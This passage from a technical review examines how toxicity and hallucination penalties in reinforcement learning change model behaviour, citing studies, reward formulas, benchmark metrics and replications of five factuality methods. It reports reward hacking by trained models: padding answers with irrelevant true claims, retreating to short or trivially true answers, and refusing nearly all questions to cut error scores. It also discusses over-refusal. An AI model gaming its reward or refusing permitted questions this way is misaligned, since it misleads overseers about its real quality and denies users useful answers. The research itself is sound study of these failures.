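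*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) changes how the model reasons instead. The model earns one reward for exploring a harmful line of thought where that is useful, and another for ending with a safe answer. It can then work out what a request would involve before deciding whether to refuse. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the lowest over-refusal of the wide range of models the paper compared, and was no less safe. Penalising visible reasoning can teach a model to hide a fault, and rewarding the exploration avoids that risk. Both methods are recent and the evidence for them comes from the people who proposed them, but they weaken the claim that over-refusal is an unavoidable consequence of safety.

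### Why a different classifier has to do the grading

Suppose 10% of a policy's replies are toxic and the classifier used in training catches 95% of them. If training eliminates all the replies the classifier catches, the measured toxicity rate falls to zero, but about 0.5% of replies are still toxic. If the policy then drifts towards phrasings the classifier misses, the true rate can rise while the measured rate stays at zero, so the classifier's score can no longer show whether training worked.

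In *Dr. Post-Training*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used PPO to detoxify GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on RealToxicityPrompts. The reward came from a hate-speech classifier, with no model of human preferences, and an independent classifier measured the results. The study compared standard PPO with a version in which each layer of the network learns only from the samples whose updates agree with the target objective. When that objective was expected reward, the new version ended with about a tenth of standard PPO's toxicity, as measured by the independent classifier. It was also less toxic than standard PPO according to three other toxicity classifiers.

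Hu and colleagues trained against one toxicity classifier and tested with another, and the lower toxicity on the second is good evidence that their method did more than exploit the first. They didn't measure what the model had stopped saying, so the result doesn't show that harmless speech survived. Two classifiers can also share a bias if people with the same blind spots labelled their data. Faal and colleagues also used different classifiers for training and testing, but Jigsaw supplied both the comments used to train the first and the Perspective API, which served as the second.

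Safety judges can disagree about whether the pass rate rose or fell during training. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tabulates seven GRPO runs, each scored by two safety judges. In six, the pass rate rose under both judges. In the seventh, it rose from 14.2% to 18.1% under Qwen3Guard but fell from 8.8% to 8.6% under gpt-oss. The Qwen3Guard developers had a different guard model, WildGuard, grade their policy's safety. But the refusal rates they plotted during training came from their own guard, so the evidence that refusals stayed low is less independent than the evidence on safety.

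### Does narrow safety training carry over?

Side effects can also be good. A model that learns not to insult people might become less prejudiced in general, so developers would need fewer separate penalties. The evidence for this is discouraging, though it is somewhat old and comes from preference training, not a toxicity penalty.

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's public data about helpful and harmless replies. They tested each model before this training, after it learned to imitate the preferred replies, and after preference training with PPO or a method that needs no reward model. The share of immoral acts that the models failed to call wrong fell from 57% to about 40%, while toxicity hardly changed. Agreement with stereotyped statements rose from under 40% to over 80%, accuracy on a test of common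 misconceptions fell by a quarter, and the models leaked more private information.

A model can thus learn to recognise a wrong act and still endorse a prejudice stated without slurs. Li and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness data taught the models to agree with whatever the user said. Most of the increase in stereotyping came from the imitation stage, so the reward was not the main cause. Even among the preferred replies, 5.7% scored as toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the preferred replies raised toxicity slightly, and the preference training that followed lowered it again.

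The guard-only reward in the Qwen experiment had no noticeable effect on benchmarks of mathematics, programming and science, although refusals rose sharply. OpenAI's rule-based rewards also left general benchmarks almost unchanged. So the damage from safety rewards seems to be limited to requests and topics that resemble the forbidden ones. Standard benchmarks contain few of those, and a developer who checked only mathematics and programming would have missed the Qwen model's increase in refusals.

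### What would decide the dispute

A controlled experiment that combines a learned reward with a toxicity penalty is still missing. It would train three policies from the same starting model, with the same learned reward and KL penalty. The first would have no toxicity penalty, the second would have a penalty based on an ordinary guard model's verdicts, and the third would have one based on verdicts corrected by people fluent in the relevant dialects. If only the second policy stopped producing some harmless speech, the cause would be the guard model's mistakes. If the second and third both did, the cause would be spillover between similar prompts, and correcting the labels would not be enough to prevent it.

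To test whether a penalty changes behaviour beyond its target, researchers would need paired prompts that differ only in dialect or in the group they name. They would have to count what the policies write as well as what they refuse, since a model can answer every question about a group but stop mentioning that group unprompted. A classifier from a different family and human raters should grade the outputs. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 2% and 4% would require about 1,100 prompts per group, whereas Welbl and colleagues' human comparison of dialects used 100 samples per setting.

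## Whether hallucination penalties make answers shorter, vaguer or padded

A hallucination penalty can make a model avoid harmless detail, much as a toxicity penalty can make it avoid harmless topics. The model can lower its error rate without learning any new facts. It can give shorter answers that keep only its highest-confidence claims, or vaguer ones that state only the obvious, such as that a novelist wrote novels. It can also pad its answers with true claims nobody asked for, or repeat one true claim in several wordings.

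Researchers disagree about how far a better reward can stop hallucination penalties from making answers shorter, vaguer or padded. None of the experiments below trains on a learned reward, but several add a judge's score for quality, which is the nearest substitute.

### How an answer can score better without improving

Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, 14 true and 6 false, for an error rate of 30%. If the model adds ten true filler claims, the rate drops to 20% (6 of 30), but all six false claims remain. The table compares this padding with two other changes. Its last column shows an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 for an answer with no errors and 0 otherwise.

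| Biography | True claims | False claims | Error rate | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 6 | 30% | 0 |
| With ten true filler claims added | 24 | 6 | 20% | 0 |
| With the six false claims removed | 14 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| Cut to the five safest claims | 5 | 0 | 0% | 1 |

Padding an answer raises a reward based on the error rate, but not an all-or-nothing reward or one that deducts a fixed amount for each false claim. None of these measures distinguishes between the last two rows, although most readers would prefer 14 true claims to five.

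The all-or-nothing reward also favours short answers more strongly, because a longer answer is more likely to contain at least one error. This is also why an override is hard to use on long answers. If each claim is 95% reliable, a 20-claim answer is free of errors only 36% of the time and a five-claim answer 77%, though the expected error rate is 5% for both. Training therefore needs something else to keep answers detailed, such as a quality score or a KL penalty that holds the policy close to a starting model that already writes detailed answers.

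### Binary RAR: a reward for avoiding contradictions

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). They took training prompts from real chatbot conversations and saved up to ten relevant web pages for each prompt in advance. After the policy writes a response, a search program picks the eight most relevant passages from those pages, and a judge model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole response with them. The reward is 1 if the judge finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

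The judge is instructed not to count omissions as errors and to accept claims that the passages neither support nor contradict. "I don't know" therefore earns a reward of 1, the same as a full and correct answer, so a model trained on this reward alone would gain nothing by answering.

With no learned reward to favour detail, the KL penalty had to preserve it. The earlier formula for the ideal policy, which multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, shows how this could work. With $\beta = 0.003$, a response that contradicts the passages becomes less likely by a factor of $e^{333}$ relative to one that doesn't, so failing responses almost disappear. Responses that pass keep their original relative probabilities. If the starting model was ten times as likely to write a particular correct biography as to say "I don't know", the ideal policy would be too.

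The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The error rate is the share of claims that the evidence doesn't support, averaged over two sets of prompts that call for long answers. Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, uses a model to compare answers, but its prompts are harder.

| Training signal | Error rate in long answers | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 54.7 | 18.7 |
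| Comparisons favouring more factual answers (DPO) | 53.4% | 53.0 | 18.3 |
| A judge's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 55.0 | 18.0 |
| A continuous claim score (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.2 | 14.9 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 53.9 | 17.9 |

VeriScore splits an answer into claims and checks each one against search results. Used as a reward, it reduced errors almost as much as Binary RAR but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. Chen, Asai and colleagues saw the model both pad its answers with irrelevant facts and fall back on high-level statements that were trivially true. The drop was smaller on Qwen3-4B, where VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score from 41.7 to 38.4 and Binary RAR raised it to 43.0.

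The best evidence that Binary RAR removed mainly incorrect claims comes from biographies, where the number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6 but the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Dropping claims at random would have left only about 4.0 correct ones. On AlpacaEval, answers also became shorter, but the win rate without correction for length stayed at 59%.

After training, the model declined to answer 55% of the short factual questions in PopQA, a test about entities of varying fame. When the researchers told it to make its best guess instead, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training. The model had learned to withhold weak guesses without losing the knowledge behind its answers.

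These results look somewhat better than they might in ordinary use. The researchers stopped a run if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, so the preserved scores partly reflect when they stopped. The method also may not transfer reliably. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gain from it on the same 8B model, using a score that also counts detail.

### How much the KL penalty and the form of the reward contributed

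When Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened the KL penalty to $\beta = 0.001$, the model exploited Binary RAR by writing very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Its answers stayed detailed at $\beta = 0.003$.

The formula alone doesn't predict this difference because it describes only where training would eventually end, and by then both settings would have eliminated nearly all failing responses and left the others in their original proportions. During training, GRPO gives passing responses in a mixed group a full-sized advantage whatever $\beta$ is, and short responses pass more often. Only the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards longer responses, and it probably failed at the lower setting because it was three times weaker there.

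The paper also lists a setting of 0.001 for its main 8B run, which kept its AlpacaEval score, and 0.003 for the 4B run. If the listing is right, the safe strength differs between models or runs, and a developer would have to find it by testing.

The researchers also tested three other forms of the reward, all of which reduced the quality of answers. The first turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.5. The second was a continuous score that counted only contradicted claims as errors, and it encouraged true but less relevant statements. The third had the Binary RAR judge rate factuality from 0 to 10, and it rewarded styles the judge happened to score highly.

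The formula for the ideal policy helps explain why finer scores cause problems. At $\beta = 0.003$, a reward lead of 0.01 multiplies a response's weight by 28, so a continuous reward strongly favors even tiny improvements in score, including those that come from padding or style. Binary RAR gives the same score to every answer in which the judge finds no contradiction, so it adds no incentive to change such an answer further. The thresholded version of VeriScore was also binary but still did harm, so what the judge counts as an error matters as well as the number of possible scores.

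### A similar reward without a KL penalty

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models with an all-or-nothing reward but without the KL penalty. Their reward for long answers is also stricter because it requires evidence for every claim. A judge deducts up to 0.2 for thin answers and a further 0.2 for garbled or repetitive text.

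The deduction for sparse answers is too small to encourage much detail. A sparse answer with no errors gets a reward of 0.8, while a detailed one gets 1 if it has no errors and 0 otherwise. The detailed answer gets a higher average reward only if it is free of errors more than 80% of the time. If it makes 20 independent claims, each would need to be correct more than about 98.9% of the time.

Multiplying the reported number of claims by the share that was correct gives the change in each kind of claim. The table covers open questions from LongFact, biographies from FactScore, and questions about a supplied document.

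| Task and model | True claims per answer | False or unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, Qwen3-4B | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Open questions, MiMo-7B | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
| Biographies, Qwen3-4B | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Biographies, MiMo-7B | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| Supplied document, Qwen3-4B | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| Supplied document, MiMo-7B | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |

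On open questions, Qwen made six fewer true claims and about two fewer false ones per answer. On questions about a document, where 84–85% of claims were already correct, the two models made about half as many true claims. The tradeoff was much better for biographies, where Qwen made more true claims than before.

Binary RAR's steady count of correct claims also came from biographies, in which most of the original claims were wrong. Shortening such answers removes mostly errors. The result may not extend to subjects the model already knows well, where shortening removes mostly facts. The steady AlpacaEval score suggests that Binary RAR did little harm elsewhere, but a win rate doesn't measure how many facts an answer leaves out.

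Wang, Yang and colleagues call the loss of detail reward hacking and tried two other remedies. The first rewarded the model when a judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's. It failed to raise the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the shorter new ones. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. It restored length but produced the lowest accuracy on all three tasks, because counting claims without checking them encourages the model to invent more.

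In the same study, an all-or-nothing reward performed about as well as one based on the share of supported claims, which was slightly better for the accuracy of individual claims. In another study, the gap between Binary RAR and VeriScore was large, but the two studies differed in their judges, training data and KL penalty.

### Adding a judge of relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, adds a quality signal directly to the reward. Early in the work, the researchers had noticed a policy padding its answers. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the policy identified him as an immigration attorney, gave a disclaimer that it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer received a high VeriScore because it was detailed and nearly all of it was true.

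Their reward has three terms. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$ in total,

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\,y \succ y_{\text{ref}}\,]$$

The first term is claim precision with 1 added to the denominator. The added 1 prevents division by zero and discourages very short answers, since one true claim scores only 0.50 and ten score 0.91. The second term rewards detail at a diminishing rate. The third adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer $y$ to the original model's answer $y_{\text{ref}}$. With $\mu = 0.1$, winning that comparison adds as much reward as ten percentage points of precision.

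The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of factual reasoning and then with GRPO, using different combinations of the reward terms. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's. A smaller model judged answers during training, so the win rate is not simply the training signal measured again.

| Reward | Claim precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
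|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone made answers more detailed and more accurate, yet GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often. The term added to the denominator of the precision reward probably kept the policy from shortening its answers, but it couldn't keep those answers on topic. Rewarding detail as well gave the highest precision in the study but also the lowest win rate.

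The relevance judge raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. DPO on preference pairs chosen for their precision reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as GRPO with the relevance judge, but its win rate was 37.8%.

Some of the differences between rows may be due to chance. At $\lambda = 0.01$, doubling the number of true claims adds only about 0.007 to the reward, which seems too little to account for eight extra supported claims per answer. The study also had no human evaluation. GPT-4o and the training judge could be biased toward the same kinds of answer, which would make the relevance term look more useful than it is.

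The VeriScore baseline in the Binary RAR study apparently scored only the claims, and it lost quality much as the precision reward did here. Given these results, a fairer baseline for Binary RAR would have included the relevance judge.

### Baichuan-M3: penalising errors mainly in good answers

Rewarding answer quality can encourage hallucination. The Chinese company Baichuan trained an earlier medical model on rubrics, and once the model met most of the common criteria, it began adding rarer clinical details to gain the remaining points. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which penalizing false claims fails to correct this. If the penalty depends on the share of claims that are false, the model adds true but trivial statements to lower that share. If the penalty is strict, the model shortens its answers and stops attempting complex reasoning.

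To prevent dilution, they first group claims that mean the same thing and count each group once. They then weight each remaining claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the response. Ten rewordings of one true claim count as one, so adding them to the earlier biography would lower its error rate only from 30% to 29% (6 of 21 claims).

The weighting seems less effective against varied filler. It compares each claim with the response rather than with the patient's question, so an irrelevant fact stated in its own sentence gets close to full weight. Ten different irrelevant facts would still lower the biography's rate to about 20%.

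The other change makes the penalty depend on how good the answer is. A judge scores the response against a medical rubric, giving a task reward $R_{\text{task}}$ between 0 and 1. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \sigma\!\left(10 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{task}} - 0.85}{0.20}\right) e$$

where $e$ is the weighted share of claims that a search-based verifier refutes or can't confirm. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ acts as a gate. At a task reward of 0.75 it applies less than 1% of the penalty, at 0.85 half, and at 0.95 over 99%. The model can thus learn to give complete medical answers before errors cost it much.

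The gate can also give a worse answer a higher total score. If two answers both have an error share of 20%, one with a task reward of 0.80 scores 0.78 in total, while one with a task reward of 0.95 scores 0.75. This reversal occurs only when the error share exceeds 8%, because below that the increase in task reward outweighs the increase in the penalty. On Baichuan's benchmark, the verifier refuted or couldn't confirm about 8% of claims even without the penalty, so the problem would seldom have mattered there. It could matter in a field where the model is wrong more often.

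With this training, the share of refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, and the share of claims the verifier couldn't confirm fell from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1.

Dou and colleagues compared three rewards by training from the same intermediate checkpoint. With the task reward alone, the HealthBench score reached about 0.68, but the hallucination rate rose to 8%. Adding a fixed penalty reduced hallucination but severely harmed medical reasoning. With the weighted and gated penalty, the hallucination rate was about 3.5% and the score was about 0.665.

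This is good evidence that a quality signal doesn't protect answers from every penalty, since the fixed-penalty run had the same task reward. It is weaker evidence for the gate, because the claim weighting changed at the same time and a smaller fixed penalty might have done nearly as well.

### Padding inside the reasoning

Rewarding each step of a model's reasoning creates another incentive to pad. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models to answer questions from a supplied text. When the final answer is right, a classifier checks each sentence of the reasoning against the text and awards +1 if the text supports it and −1 if not. When the answer is wrong, all the reasoning gets −1.

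Every supported sentence earns a reward, however little it adds. One model was asked which of two films had the director who was born earlier. It mentioned both birth dates but never compared them, and instead kept repeating who had directed which film.

The researchers responded by penalizing redundant sentences. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning, finds the most similar earlier sentence. If the similarity exceeds 0.9, the new sentence's reward drops by 0.2 for each time the reasoning has repeated that earlier sentence, so the fifth repeat earns 0 instead of 1. Since the update compares each reward with the group's average, a reward of 0 discourages the sentence whenever that average is positive. The researchers also penalized repeated sequences of words.

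Nie and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each penalty removed in turn. They measured accuracy as an F1 score for overlap with the reference answer, and faithfulness as the share of answers that a judge found consistent with the text.

| Training signal | Accuracy | Faithful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 62.3 | 79.8% |
| Without the penalty for redundant sentences | 61.1 | 77.9% |
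| Without the penalty for repeated word sequences | 54.7 | 74.1% |

The penalty for repeated words had a much larger effect than the penalty based on comparing meanings. Both target repetition, so neither would stop a model from adding new, irrelevant facts. The padding in this study was in the reasoning, which users may never read, so the study is better evidence about training than about the quality of finished answers.

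### What protects an answer most

Of the three safeguards, a quality signal has the strongest support. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues changed a single term in the reward, win rate rose by 10.9 points and precision fell by 1.6. A quality signal is also the only safeguard that can reward a relevant answer over an irrelevant one when both are equally accurate. But it needs to be combined with a factuality penalty, because the quality rating in the Binary RAR study raised the error rate when it was the only reward. In one example from that study, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by just 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

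A KL penalty matters most when the reward contains no quality signal, as in Binary RAR. It can preserve the starting model's level of detail but can't improve on it. Its effect also depends on how heavily it is weighted, and it evidently didn't keep answers from getting worse in the model trained on VeriScore.

The form of the penalty mainly determines which shortcut raises the model's reward. A model can reduce a penalty on its error rate by padding its answers, while shorter answers make an all-or-nothing reward easier to earn. It is uncertain how much this matters, because the choice between a continuous and a yes-or-no score made a large difference in one study and little in another.

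When a developer adds a hallucination penalty to a learned reward, the learned reward could serve as the quality signal. It should give very short answers low scores if annotators disliked them. If annotators were impressed by length, though, it would also reward padding, and the penalty would have to counteract that preference. The developer could detect either problem during training by tracking the number of relevant true claims per answer alongside the error rate.

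## Whether lower hallucination scores mean fewer false statements

Most of the reductions in hallucination described so far are reductions in a score, which usually comes from a language model grading another model's answers. A lower score can mean fewer false statements, but it can also result from shorter answers, as in the previous section, or from leaving refusals out of the calculation. Developers of factuality methods have published large improvements, but the first independent team to rebuild five of those methods on one model found almost no improvement.

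### Short questions: the same answers, different rankings

Graders of short factual questions usually follow SimpleQA and sort each response into one of three classes: correct, incorrect or not attempted. Researchers then turn the three counts into a score, and the choice of formula can decide which model looks better. Suppose two models face the same 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
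|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 40 | |
| Incorrect | 30 | 15 | |
| Not attempted | 10 | 45 | |
| Accuracy (correct out of all questions) | 60% | 40% | A |
| Error rate (incorrect out of all questions) | 30% | 15% | B |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 67% | 73% | B |
| Correct minus incorrect | +30 | +25 | A |
| Correct minus three times incorrect | −30 | −5 | B |

Model A answers more questions correctly than model B but also guesses more often. Their scores are equal when each error is penalized 1.33 points, which corresponds to answering only when at least 57% sure. Calling either model more reliable therefore implies a judgment about how bad an error is.

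Accuracy on attempted questions is the easiest of these scores to inflate, because a model that answered only one question and got it right would score 100%. Accuracy over all questions instead encourages guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argued. An error penalty that makes a model abstain more can therefore raise its accuracy on attempted questions while lowering its accuracy over all questions.

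### Leading models on a test that deducts for errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark around the fourth formula in the table, correct minus incorrect. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without search, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong. The grader, another language model, has a fourth class for partially correct answers, such as "25" where the right figure is 24.8. With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions, the two main measures are

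$$\text{Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right. Among the rest, it measures how often the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer, which differs from how often a user receives a false answer. Model A's rate would be 75% (30 of 40) and model B's 25% (15 of 60). A third model with 85 right answers and 15 wrong ones would have a rate of 100%, although it makes the same number of false statements as B.

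Real models show the same effect. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Claude Fable 5.1 at 67.2% accuracy with a hallucination rate of 72.6%, so it answered about 24% wrongly. The newer model's hallucination rate was nearly three times as high, but it gave only slightly more false answers and about four times as many correct ones.

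The same model's share of correct answers was 1.8 points higher than that of its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. On these figures, its share of false answers also rose by about 1.8 points, so its index score stayed level. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the benchmark than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

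Scores on the index have risen a lot since launch, when only three of 36 models scored above zero and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but gave wrong answers to about half of all questions. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model refusing every question would have scored 0 and come fourth.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. At the start of November, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, which together with its score implies that it answered about 22% of questions wrongly. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its score imply about 59% correct answers and just under 5% false ones. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave roughly nine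 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones, so it would be the better model only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does at most about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) presented Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. By November another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of only 4%, but it was not among the top three on the index. In September MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate Artificial Analysis reported on the older questions, at 1%. A model that small can store few facts, so it presumably reached that rate by declining to answer almost every question.

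None of these scores can show whether an error penalty works. They compare finished products that differ in size, data and training, and a developer could have lowered a model's error rate by changing any of these.

### Long answers: splitting text into claims

A biography or a medical explanation has no single right answer to compare it with. Scoring programs for long answers therefore work in steps. A language model splits the text into separate claims, a search program looks for evidence on each one, and a model decides whether the evidence supports the claim. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, describe how the three best-known programs differ:

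- **FActScore** splits a text into atomic facts, each a single piece of information. Its extraction method suits only biographies.
- **SAFE** handles other subjects. It rewrites claims with vague references, such as "he joined the firm", so that they make sense alone, and it drops claims that are irrelevant to the question.
- **VeriScore** extracts only claims that evidence could settle, and reads the neighbouring sentences as it does so, which makes the rewriting unnecessary. It has no relevance check, because its developers argued that SAFE's check also threw out many verifiable claims.

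If a response contains $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, claim precision is $P = S/T$. Precision alone favours very short answers, so many studies add a recall term that asks whether the response contains at least $K$ supported claims, and combine the two:

$$R_K = \min\!\Big(1, \frac{S}{K}\Big), \qquad \text{F1@}K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

The invented biography from the previous section, with 14 true claims and six false ones, gives these scores at $K = 20$:

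| Biography | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (14 of 20 claims true) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| With ten true filler claims added (24 of 30) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| With the six false claims removed (14 of 14) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Cut to the five safest claims (5 of 5) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

F1@20 correctly penalizes the five-claim biography. But it ranks the padded version, which still contains all six false claims, above the version with none. Removing the filler before scoring would bring the padded version's score back to 0.70.

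Hallucination scores also depend on what counts as support for a claim. HalluHard, a benchmark of three-turn conversations, separates two errors: citing a source that doesn't exist, and citing a real source that doesn't support the claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that, for Claude Opus 4.5 on research questions, web search cut the first error from 38.6% to 7% and the second from 83.9% to 29.5%. A program can easily check whether a reference exists, but a penalty based on that check would miss most of the errors made by a model with search.

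### Five methods rebuilt

Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five published methods, first as their developers had described them and then on one shared model.

| Method | Training | What the training favours |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | DPO on ranked pairs of responses | Higher claim precision on factual requests |
| FactAlign | Good-or-bad labels for responses and sentences | F1@100 above the model's own average |
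| KnowRL | GRPO | +2 for a right answer, +1 for abstaining, −1 for a wrong answer, plus terms for format and for facts in the reasoning |
| FactGRPO | A variant of GRPO | Precision, detail and a relevance judge |
| FAITH | PPO | A learned correctness score, plus between −2 and +2 depending on what the model seems to know |

FactGRPO is the method from Meta's *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and the previous section described its reward. None of the five methods subtracts a penalty from a reward fitted to human preferences. FAITH comes closest, but its developers trained its reward model on whether answers match a reference.

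No method reproduced in full, but some failures were much more serious than others. The most encouraging result came from FactAlign's released model, which made fewer false claims without losing detail. On 190 prompts, it averaged 12.0 unsupported claims per response, down from 14.7 for the model it started from, while supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4. When the team trained a smaller model by the same method, F1@100 fell by 2.6 points. They had left out the general-purpose data that FactAlign's developers mixed in, so the gain probably depends on that data as well as on the factuality labels.

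In a replication with a 70-billion-parameter model, FLAME's biographies scored 2.6 points higher on factuality than those of a model given standard preference training (DPO), compared with a published gain of 5.6. FLAME's factuality training didn't raise the score. Standard DPO lowered it from 53.9 to 51.6, while the factuality-aware version lowered it from 54.6 to 54.2, so the method mostly avoided the loss of factuality that standard DPO causes. The replication didn't support the published claim that FLAME preserves helpfulness. Judges preferred its answers to the standard model's in 37.7% of comparisons, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. The replication used substitute reward models and a newer judge for this comparison, which may explain part of the gap.

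KnowRL reports that accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 1.92% to 4.56%, and a test of the released model on 500 questions also showed a gain, from 2.00% to 5.71%. Accuracy rose in that test even though right answers fell from nine to two, because the measure excludes refusals, which rose from 10.2% to 93.0%. False answers fell from 440 to 33, which might satisfy a developer who wanted only fewer false statements, but the model did so mainly by refusing to answer. The reward encourages this because abstaining earns +1, so answering is worthwhile only if the model is at least two-thirds sure.

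KnowRL was also sensitive to its training setup. The model ended up refusing 97–100% of the time when trained at the learning rate in the released code, or when not first trained on supervised examples. With the supervised stage and the learning rate given in the paper, its refusal rate stayed near 0.2% during training.

The other two reproductions were only partial tests. FactGRPO's precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on a set of factual requests called Alpaca-Fact, compared with published gains of 21.2 and 19.5. The number of supported claims fell. The team had about a tenth of the original training budget, and they treat the result as a limit on what that budget achieves. For FAITH, they left out the last stage, which corrects answers with retrieved text. Reinforcement learning produced an average gain of 0.33 points, compared with 1.20 in the comparable published test.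 The model almost never refused, although it classified 17% to 56% of the questions, depending on the dataset, as ones it couldn't answer.

Amatya and colleagues contacted all five groups about differences between the released code and the papers. Only FAITH's developers had replied by the time the study came out. They supplied missing training data and confirmed that they had lost one configuration file.

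### On one model and one set of tests

To compare the five methods directly, the researchers used each one to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original network unchanged. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and two sets of prompts that call for long answers. The table gives short-answer results as correct / false / abstained. The last column gives F1@20 after a language model removed irrelevant claims.

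| Method | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | Supported claims per biography | Biography precision | Filtered F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 3.4 / 15.4 / 81.2% | 41.6 / 47.6 / 10.8% | 12.0 | 35.1% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 3.2 / 11.7 / 85.1% | 42.4 / 46.8 / 10.8% | 10.6 | 33.8% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 / 15.5 / 81.3% | 43.5 / 45.4 / 11.1% | 11.7 | 34.3% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 / 14.6 / 82.2% | 40.3 / 47.3 / 12.4% | 11.3 | 28.1% | 0.291 |
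| FactGRPO | 5.2 / 53.4 / 41.4% | 23.1 / 40.1 / 36.8% | 10.1 | 34.2% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 4.9 / 95.1 / 0.0% | 17.0 / 80.1 / 2.9% | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.036 |

The paper concludes that no method significantly beats the untrained model, with two exceptions on biographies. FAITH's filtered precision was significantly higher, but only because its answers to biography requests were about three words long. FactGRPO's filtered F1 rose by 0.017. That gain was no longer significant when the researchers changed $K$ from 20 to 23, although FactGRPO also scored higher when they checked claims against Wikipedia.

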